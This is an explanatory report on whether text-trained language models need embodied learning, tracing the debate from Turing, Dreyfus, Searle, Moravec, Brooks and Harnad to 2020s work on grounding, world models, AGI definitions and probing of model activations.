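# Embodied learning and language models without bodies: have text-trained models reached a limit?

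## What is claimed, and the terms the claim uses

Embodied learning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions through a physical or simulated body. A toddler who tips over a cup and gets wet is learning this way. To build a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, engineers first train a neural network on a vast amount of writing until it predicts text well. Researchers have argued since 1950 about whether a machine can become intelligent without a body. The argument has become more pressing because language models now write software and help solve open problems in mathematics without ever having handled an object.

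A short version of the argument appears in The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, a news report of February 2026 about RentAHuman, a website through which AI programs hire people for errands. Language models, according to the report, cannot access the physical world, and some researchers believe that advanced AI requires embodied learning (though they usually have robots in mind, not hired humans). The two statements sit side by side and are easy to take for one. In wider discussion people often run together four:

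1. Language models cannot act physically.
2. Language models do not understand physical things.
3. Advanced AI is impossible without embodied learning.
4. Progress from language models has stopped.

Any one of these could be true while the other three are false, as the "coffee test" illustrates. To pass, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the test loosely to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

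In the first example, a model sees the kitchen only through a visitor's phone. It spots the coffee behind the flour, notices a crack in the jug and tells the visitor to use a saucepan. Claim 1 holds because the model cannot lift the saucepan. But it understands the kitchen, it gained that understanding without a body, and nothing limits how advanced its successors can become. In the second example, a model controls a robot that can lift things, but it pours the water before putting the jug underneath because it doesn't understand where the water will go. If more text and video would fix this in the next version, only claim 2 is true.

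Only claim 3 would be true if the robot made decent coffee in most kitchens and each new model did a little better, but the skill to cope with every kitchen came only from months of practice with real jugs. Only claim 4 would be true if the model understood the kitchen and made the coffee, but its successors were no better at this or anything else because their developers had run out of useful data. Some other kind of program, also without a body, would then overtake them.

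Keeping the claims separate matters because people often use evidence against one to argue against another. If a language model steers a robot well, that refutes claim 1, but it doesn't refute claim 3 if the model learned to steer from robot data.

Some of the claims are about whether a model can act physically, and others are about whether it understands physical things. Whether it can act depends mostly on what it is connected to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robot body as one of several channels of influence, along with software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators, and says the physical consequences come from the actions these channels permit. Understanding is a question of ability, and there is evidence that models are weak in this area. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of an international scientific review from February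 2026, reports that general-purpose models could excel at complex work and still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space.

Claim 4, taken literally, is the weakest of the four. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years for a more serious version of the claim, that the method has a ceiling regardless of how well current models perform.

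### How a language model learns

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. If "she poured the coffee into the" is followed by "cup", a network that gave "cup" a probability of 0.25 incurs a penalty of about 1.39. At 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.69. The program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

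A network predicts text better if it has learned that coffee goes into cups and not into sieves, so training rewards learning whatever regularities of the world show up in writing. But the training involves no actual cups. The symbol grounding problem, as philosophers call it, is whether such training ever connects words to the things they refer to.

Developers train models further after this first stage. For that later training, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists examples of instructions, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems that take several steps, including theorem-proving. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model therefore learns from the consequences of its own outputs as well as from reading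 text, even though it has no body. Descriptions of language models as pure imitators of text tend to leave this out.

The timing of this learning also matters. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, point out that large language models have only two time scales: a long and expensive training, and then use, during which the weights stay fixed. So installing a finished model in a robot gives it a body but not embodied learning. If the robot drops a jug, the model can take account of the accident only while a record of it remains in its input text, unless somebody later trains the model on it.

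### Agents and closed loops

A model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, carries it out. The harness then adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites two early research systems from 2023. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer trained a model to choose which calls to make to other software and to use the results.

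In a closed loop, a system's output changes something outside it, and its next input reflects that change. A person pouring coffee works in a closed loop when they watch the level rise and stop pouring. So does a coding agent when it runs a program, reads the error message and edits the line at fault. Someone who shouts a recipe from another room works in an open loop, because they don't see the result.

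Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as an autonomous one in feedback with an environment, with sensors to receive input and actuators to act. Such a system, they add, usually has a body with physical constraints and must cope with delays between perceiving and moving. These delays are a large part of the difference a body makes. An error message stays the same while a coding agent thinks about it for ten minutes, but water keeps running while a robot decides whether to turn off the tap. Some physical actions, such as spilling coffee, also can't be undone the way a programmer can restore a deleted file.

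The definition covers simulated systems, so a virtual robot in a virtual kitchen counts as embodied. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment more narrowly, as spatial presence in the physical world, although they also refer to virtual embodiment. Two people who disagree about whether AI needs a body may therefore disagree only about whether a simulated body counts.

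### Watching video and acting

Video contains much that writing leaves out, such as how fast a liquid runs or how a lid gives way. Learning from video still differs from embodied learning because the viewer cannot affect what happens next.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates two kinds of prediction. A passive model predicts the next frames from the earlier frames alone, or P(future | past). An action-conditioned model also takes a command as input and predicts what would result from it, or P(future | past, action).

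*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that even when the training data include actions, a model can learn what usually follows an action without learning what the action causes, because the skilled people and robots in the recordings choose actions that already suit the scene. Suppose that in a thousand videos, baristas press the coffee machine's button only when a cup is in place, and coffee fills the cup every time. A model can learn from this that a pressed button means a full cup. If it is then told to press the button with no cup there, it may well draw a full cup anyway. It may even draw one when told not to press the button.

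As a remedy, the survey proposes data with branch points, disturbed actions and failures, along with tests that keep the starting situation the same and change one thing about the action. A learner with a body can make such data for itself. It can press the button once without the cup and see what happens. This seems to be the best reason to think that embodied learning offers something that no amount of ordinary video does, but it concerns the ability to intervene, which is not quite the same as having a body. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent needs interaction to understand causes, and that a consistent digital environment can supply it.

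Some kinds of training fall between watching and doing. *WoW* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model must learn from large amounts of real interaction data to gain physical intuition, and describes a video-generating model trained on 2 million recorded robot trajectories, covering 5,275 tasks and 12 robots. Those recordings tie movements to outcomes, which a cooking video does not, but they show only the outcomes of actions that were tried at the time. Robots that learn from human demonstrations also fall between watching and doing, so counting them simply as learners from experience would be misleading.

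### "Text-only" in 2026

The frontier models of 2026 take in more than text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only on text and accepted no other input. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro on text, code, images, audio and video together, and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card lists text, images, audio and video as inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists text and images as inputs, with no support for audio or video. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also reads text and images, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports gains in the model's use of computers but still calls it a "large language model".

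"Text-only" now describes older models and one part of the training data. A model that also takes in images, sound or video is multimodal. Neither term implies that the model has a body. All four of the newer models output text, which other software can turn into a mouse click, a bank transfer or a command to a motor, and a photograph given to a model was still taken by somebody else. It is therefore out of date to argue that language models have only ever seen words, though the objection that they have never moved anything and felt it resist may still apply to most of their training.

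### What counts as advanced

Whether claim 3 is true, that advanced AI is impossible without embodied learning, depends heavily on what "advanced" means. It usually refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definitions have changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

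Current definitions of AGI differ on whether physical skills count. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes two of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying how much of that work is physical. On a 2023 Google DeepMind scale, the lowest level of AGI matches unskilled people in non-physical tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or actuators. By their scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5, in 2025, reached 57%. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so the widest gap this test found was unrelated to physical skill.

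*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, does include movement. It lists control of a body or robot next to control of a computer and use of tools. It also lists learning by watching others separately from learning by practice. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) reports a stronger view in its field, that embodiment is either an essential route to AGI or should be part of the definition. If AGI is defined to include embodiment, claim 3 is close to true by definition, and its truth would not show what machines can learn.

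The rest of this report uses two standards. The first is doing remote work, meaning anything a person does through a screen, as well as a person does it. Under this standard, claim 3 implies that at least one desk job will stay out of reach of every system that has not learned through a body, which is a bold prediction. The second standard is doing everything a person can do, including physical tasks such as making coffee. Pouring coffee trivially requires a body, but that doesn't mean a system must have practised with one to know how to pour. If a model that had never trained on any robot could operate an unfamiliar one as well as a skilled person, it would meet the second standard and refute claim 3.

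CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined how leading Chinese AI scientists and the Chinese government approach embodiment as a remedy for the limits of large statistical models. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main reason is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents, humans and other animals, have bodies, and that animal and human abilities form an evolutionary continuum. This is a reason to take the idea seriously, but a weak one for calling a body necessary, since every agreed example is also made of living cells. They also allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and reserve "actual" general intelligence for something that embodiment may help to reach. No experiment can distinguish the two unless someone specifies what an actual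 intelligence could do that a simulated one could not.

Ma and Narayanan argue the opposite case. They define intelligence as four things (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience) and contend that a digital agent can have all of them. In their example, an agent tries to earn money online with the help of a human who passes identity checks and transfers funds on its instructions. They grant that physical intuition may need a body but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. They acknowledge that their argument depends on their definition, which anyone who thinks that making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes intelligence will reject. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on perception and movement, but concludes that the evidence does not support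 the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence.

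## The early case that intelligence needs a body, 1950 to 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked where to start in building machines that could compete with people in intellectual work. One option was an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

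Most AI researchers of the following decades took something like the chess route, and a series of critics argued that it would fail. These critics disagreed about what a machine needs to be intelligent, although people now tend to group them together as the case for embodiment. Some thought a machine must move around in the world, others thought eyes and ears would be enough, and one thought that neither would help.

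### Turing's child machine

Turing did not think a body mattered much. In his imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the typed format because it separates physical from intellectual abilities. He thought a machine should not lose marks for lacking human skin, any more than a man should for losing a race against an aeroplane.

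Turing estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for the imitation game in fifty years, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but these carry very little information, so the pupil would also need to be taught through language. The machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but this didn't worry Turing. In his view, the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

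Helen Keller's education supports Turing's argument less than he wanted, because she had hands and her teacher reached her through touch. Her case shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but not that it can do without a body. Turing's paper still counts against claim 3, that advanced AI is impossible without embodied learning, because even his child-teaching route requires only sensory input and a teacher. Today's language models followed neither of his routes exactly. Their developers kept the blank starting state and the rewards, but replaced most of the pointing and naming with large amounts of text.

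### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Turing also discussed an objection that later became famous, that nobody can write rules telling a person what to do in every situation. If a traffic light shows red and green at once, a driver may decide to stop, but that decision can create a new difficulty that no rule covers. Turing agreed that no complete rulebook exists. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how their bodies work. People without a complete set of rules could still obey such laws, and so might still be machines of some sort.

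In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked the AI programs of the time, which followed explicit rules. He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two of them. He argued that the other two would require an entirely different kind of computer, and that the human brain was the only existing prototype.

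One of his examples was betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness and notice one when it matters. A program that tried to check them all would never finish, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes lose to a person who noticed one of those. Adding a rule for choosing the relevant facts doesn't solve this, because the program then needs another rule for when to apply the first.

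By the early 1970s his argument included the body. He argued that people recognise something by starting with an expectation of the whole and filling in the details afterwards. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk tastes neither water nor milk for a moment, because the expectation was supplying the meaning. He thought this kind of anticipation belongs to a body that moves and handles things, and he suspected that detached reasoning develops from this anticipation. If so, a brain in a bottle might not cope with new situations at all. This argument supports claim 3, and it requires a real body with purposes and needs, not just a camera.

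The objection to rules was strong against the kind of AI it originally targeted. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools of AI. One treated minds and computers as symbol-manipulating systems and relied on logic, while the other simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models descend from the second school, and no programmer has to write them a rule about goldenrod, so the objection does not easily apply to them.

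His argument about the body has held up less well. He thought further progress was unlikely on machines that turn speech into text, because listeners use the meaning of a whole sentence to work out its sounds. Listeners do use meaning this way, but phones now take dictation well. Their networks learned to use context by training on recordings and text, without a body.

### The Chinese Room and the robot reply

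Dreyfus expected the machines to fail, but the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even if they succeeded, they would understand nothing. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, though this was not in the story.

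Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. They also give him rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone. He follows the rules and passes symbols back out, and if the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

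Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. This answer may not work, because a person can understand English even though no single neuron in their brain does.

The "robot reply", which Searle attributes to Yale, matters more to the question of whether intelligence needs a body. Its defenders suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The computer's symbols would then be connected to real objects, such as hamburgers, and not only to other symbols.

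Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out make the motors move its legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also pointed out that people who make the robot reply give up part of their own position, because they accept that understanding requires causal relations with the outside world as well as the manipulation of symbols.

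John Searle held that anything that understands must have internal causal powers equal to those of the brain, and that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thought Martians with brains made of other materials might also understand. He compared this to photosynthesis, where it is an empirical question whether a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll could do the same job.

The Chinese Room therefore supports a very strong form of claim 2, that language models do not understand physical things, because it implies that no program understands anything merely by running. Adding a body or senses would not change this, so people who cite the argument as a reason to build robots are mistaken. The argument also places no limit on what machines can do, since Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

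### Moravec's paradox

Robotics researchers made a more practical argument. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how computers could reason well before they could reliably handle objects. By 1965, they were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers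 that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only robots that could move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and humans are not very good at it in absolute terms. People don't notice how hard seeing is because everyone can do it.

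He compared computer vision programs with the nerve cells of the retina and estimated that matching a human retina takes about a billion computations per second, and matching a whole brain about ten trillion. He also estimated that average computers of the time were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

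Moravec's paradox predicts that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the reverse order of their evolution, with arithmetic first, then chess and proving theorems, and handling objects last. This has held up well for mathematics and robots, but not for common sense. Moravec considered common sense hard for machines, and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Language models rarely make that kind of mistake, and they learned to avoid it mostly from text.

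His dates were less successful. He expected robots to be able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, to learn from experience by 2020, and by 2030 to rehearse a task in a simulation of the room before acting. In a later retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he linked progress to computing power. He wrote that robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances fast after the computers available to robotics outgrew one million instructions per second around 1990 and reached a hundred million a few years later. Computing power cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary graphics cards passed his figure of ten trillion operations per second years ago and robot hands remained clumsy.

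Given Moravec's paradox, it is unsurprising that a model good at mathematics is still weak at physical tasks, which fits a mild version of claim 2. The paradox doesn't support claim 3, because it implies that movement takes a lot of computation, not that a machine must move before it can reason. The chess computers are evidence that a machine can reason without moving. Moravec did think that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, but that doesn't imply that a body is necessary.

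### Brooks and robots without a model

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) inferred from the timing of evolution that language and reason are rather simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

Brooks knew that the same dates could also mean that progress sped up because symbols had appeared, in which case engineers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He argued against this by pointing out that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a reasonable argument about the mobile robots of 1990, but it is much weaker for mathematics or programming, where systems that started from text have since done very well.

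In a conventional robot of the time, one program turned sensor readings into a symbolic description of the room, another used the description to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the description was wrong. Brooks did away with the description. He wrote that the world is "its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough.

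He built the control program in layers, each of which links sensing to action and produces a behaviour of its own. His first robot, Allen, measured distances with sonar and had three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance, so a wall half a metre away pushes four times as hard as a wall one metre away. The program adds up the pushes and, if the total is large enough, drives the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.
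2. The middle layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction, adds the pushes from nearby obstacles, and sends the sum to the motors in place of the lowest layer's direction.
3. The top layer looks for distant places and heads for them. Since avoiding obstacles may take the robot off course, this layer measures how far and in which direction the robot has actually travelled, and sends corrections.

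A higher layer took control by replacing the messages on a lower layer's wire. In most of the robots each replacement lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages. If it stopped, the lower layer regained control. Brooks could therefore add abilities without rewriting the ones that already worked.

Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its parts did not send each other messages. One behaviour found a can with a laser and lined the robot up in front of it. The behaviours that controlled the arm monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. As a result, if a person handed Herbert a can, it would grasp it and retract its arm as usual, although nobody had programmed it for that situation.

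Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat, with no central record of where its legs were. Another robot, Toto, built maps. Whenever it came across a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of a set of identical behaviours began to represent that place and formed links to its neighbours. To reach a goal, Toto spread a signal from the goal along these links. A map is a kind of model, so Toto stretched the idea of having no model, but no central program stored or read the map.

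Brooks acknowledged that he did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, combine several sources of perception when a task needed them together, or automate the design of behaviours and the connections between them. Engineers designed each behaviour by hand, and every addition could interfere with the existing ones. He hoped that what had worked for his robots on simple tasks, such as collecting soda cans and moving through corridors, would extend to sophisticated ones, but admitted that he had no proof.

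Of all these arguments, Brooks's comes closest to claim 3. It explicitly requires a body with sensors and actuators, and he dismissed typed input and output as ungrounded. But his robots support the case for having a body more than the case for learning through one. Apart from Toto's maps, they learned very little, because people had programmed their skills. They showed that a machine can do a surprising amount in a real office with hardly any internal model, but not that reasoning would eventually emerge if engineers kept adding layers. Brooks defended his programme by saying that nobody should deny an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess. That is fair, but he needed the stronger claim that a machine could only acquire abilities like chess by first developing the kind of intelligence an elephant has.

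### Harnad's dictionary

Also in 1990, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, turned Searle's puzzle into something closer to an engineering problem. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

If Chinese is your second language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible if Chinese has to be your first language, and he considered a machine that has only symbols to be in this situation. The machine's words mean nothing to it, though they may make sense to the people who read them, as the words in a book do.

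Plugging in a camera was not enough of an answer for him, because the difficult part is picking out which things in the picture a word refers to. His solution builds meaning from the bottom up:

1. The system keeps a copy of what reaches its senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing copies it can judge whether two things look alike, but not what they are.
2. It filters these copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from things it might confuse with horses. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback on the correct name. The word "horse" is now attached to horses.
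3. It combines such grounded words into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" both have their own connection to the senses, then "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes. A system that has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

The third step means that once a basic set of words has been connected to the senses, the rest of the language can be learned from definitions alone. Harnad did not say how large the basic set must be. If a few thousand labelled pictures are enough, grounding is a modest addition to a system trained on text, but it may take much more if the set includes "heavy", "slippery" and "about to fall".

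Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, place Harnad and Brooks in a common tradition that treats intelligence as fundamentally embodied, and describe a model that steered a small robot without any embodied training. But Harnad's proposal is easier to satisfy than Brooks's. He describes a causal link from an object, through the senses, to a learned category. He mentions a history of behavioural interactions with objects, and he includes manipulating things among the human abilities that a full theory must explain, but his example of the horse and the zebra requires only images and names.

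Harnad's argument therefore supports claim 2 for a text-only model, though it requires sensory input, not necessarily a body. It bears less on a multimodal model, which has learned to connect words with pictures. Even for text-only models the argument is now disputed, because the text of a whole civilisation contains far more structure than a dictionary. Searle's objection still applies to a system with a digital camera, because the camera's output is numbers. Harnad accepted that his scheme could not guarantee subjective meaning, but he thought a system that could discriminate, identify and describe things as people do was as close as anyone could hope to get.

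### Concepts that come from the body

Harnad was mostly concerned with words for things that people can see. In work published between about 1980 and 1999, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made a broader proposal that also covers abstract thought. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) summarize it in *Position* as the view that reason is grounded in bodily experience and not in abstract laws.

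Much of Lakoff and Johnson's evidence comes from everyday metaphors. Prices rise and fall, people grasp an idea, and a friend is warm or distant. They argue that people also think in these terms. A child sees the water in a glass rise as someone pours in more, learns to associate quantity with height, and later thinks about prices and exam results in the same way. If so, people build abstract concepts out of physical ones, and a being with a very different body might have different concepts.

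If that is right, it seems to set the highest requirement. The concepts come from a body that stands upright, gets cold and holds things in its hands, so a wheeled robot with sensors would not be enough. But the thesis is about how people acquire their concepts. It supports claim 2 only if every later learner has to acquire them in the same way, and claim 3 only if advanced AI also needs concepts that are human in this sense. A person blind from birth can use the phrase "I see what you mean" correctly. The metaphors are also common in written text, so a language model can learn how people reason with them, even if it misses the experience behind them.

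According to a short history in Communications of the ACM, Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in 1999 that intelligence is a product of an agent's entire bodily structure, not only of its brain or its algorithms.

Advocates of embodiment often cite a much older experiment. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten controlled the movement and the other could only watch, though both received the same visual input. As Paolo and colleagues recount, the active kitten developed normal vision and the passive one did not. This is better evidence than any of the thought experiments that acting can teach something that watching does not. Both kittens had bodies and working eyes, so the learning required control over their own movement. The finding concerns how vision develops in kittens, however, and does not show whether an artificial network has the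 same need. In 2000 nobody had a network with enough knowledge of the world to test that seriously.

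## What text alone can teach about the physical world, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph about almost anything, including swimming, sewing and making coffee. That year, two groups of researchers argued that a model trained only on text would always miss something. Both arguments were specific enough that later experiments can count for or against them.

### The octopus on the cable

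Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus finds the cable and listens in. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's reply to almost anything A sends. Then the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

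The octopus handles small talk well. If A mentions a lovely sunset, it sends back the sort of thing B used to say about sunsets. It has more trouble when A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B's copy turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may get away with "Great idea!", because B often answered A's news like that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on turning them into a weapon. Nothing B ever said helps with this, so the octopus has no idea what to send, and if A survives, she discovers that she hasn't been talking to B.

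Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, sounds or the bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker wants to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only form. They conclude that a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning. This is a very strong version of claim 2 (that language models do not understand physical things), since it implies that no amount of extra text would help. It does not support claim 3, that advanced AI needs embodied learning, because the argument no longer applies if the training data pair words with pictures.

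The story depends on the octopus having overheard only two people chatting. A language model has trained on text from millions of people, including hunting stories, survival manuals and instructions for making a spear, and a current chatbot gives sensible advice about the bear. If Bender and Koller reply that the chatbot still doesn't know what a bear is, they are right by their definition of meaning, but the missing meaning makes no difference to A. Their argument is then close to Searle's, which allowed that a system could answer perfectly without understanding.

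Having no access to coconuts is also different from having no information about them. People write that coconuts are hard and heavy because they are, so text carries information about the world. It takes experiments, rather than a definition, to find out how much of the world's structure survives in text.

### Five levels of experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, started from a familiar claim in their field, that you can't learn a language from the radio. They thought that training a network on the internet was much the same attempt. In their scheme, the experience a learner can draw on comes in five levels, and each adds something to the one before:

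1. Corpus: a limited, carefully prepared collection of text.
2. Internet: in the limit, everything people have ever written.
3. Perception: sights, sounds and touch.
4. Embodiment: acting in a real or virtual world and observing the results.
5. Social: using language on other people and finding out what it does to them.

They illustrated the levels with a question: is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana? A learner at the first level may know only that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. One trained on text from the internet may pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll. With video, it can see that an orange is softer than a baseball, but it will probably misjudge the force needed to squash one, because people treat baseballs more roughly. A learner that has handled all three can appreciate both answers, because an orange has about the weight and texture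 of a baseball but, like a banana, has a peel and is edible.

Bisk and colleagues also predicted that a learner with endless video but no body probably could not tell whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown either.

"Experience Grounds Language" (2020) argued that training on text was already giving diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must guess the last word of a passage, models with 1.5 billion, 8.3 billion and 17 billion weights scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained only 8 points and still got about a quarter wrong. This turned out to be a poor forecast, as later models went far beyond GPT-3, although partly through the further training that developers now add after the initial training on text.

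Chatbots now answer the frisbee question easily too, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the question has been on the internet since 2020. Any question that can be put into words has probably also been answered in writing somewhere, so written quizzes are a poor test of what writing leaves out.

The order of the levels is also doubtful. Bisk and colleagues put social experience above embodiment, so a learner would need a body before it could learn from the effects of its words. But developers have since trained chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, which gave the models a limited kind of social experience without embodiment, the fourth level.

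### Reading a map out of a network

If text carries information about the world, some of that information should be findable inside a model trained on it. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. In the largest Llama-2 model, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 8,192 numbers, and nobody decided in advance what any of them represents.

A probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact from these numbers. To look for geography, researchers run thousands of place names through the model and save the activations for each one. They then fit one formula for latitude and another for longitude, each of which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the matrix A holds the activations and Y holds the true coordinates, the fitted weights W minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the prediction error, and the second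 penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

The researchers test the formula on places they left out when fitting it. If the formula puts Lisbon in roughly the right place without having been fitted to Lisbon's coordinates, the activations must contain some information about location. The formula has to be simple, because a complicated one could learn a lot of geography by itself.

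In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places around the world from a model's activations. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in coordinates. It explained only 36% for points of interest in New York City, presumably because few people write about many of them. Probes for time explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the results, so the activations seem to contain the location whenever the name appears.

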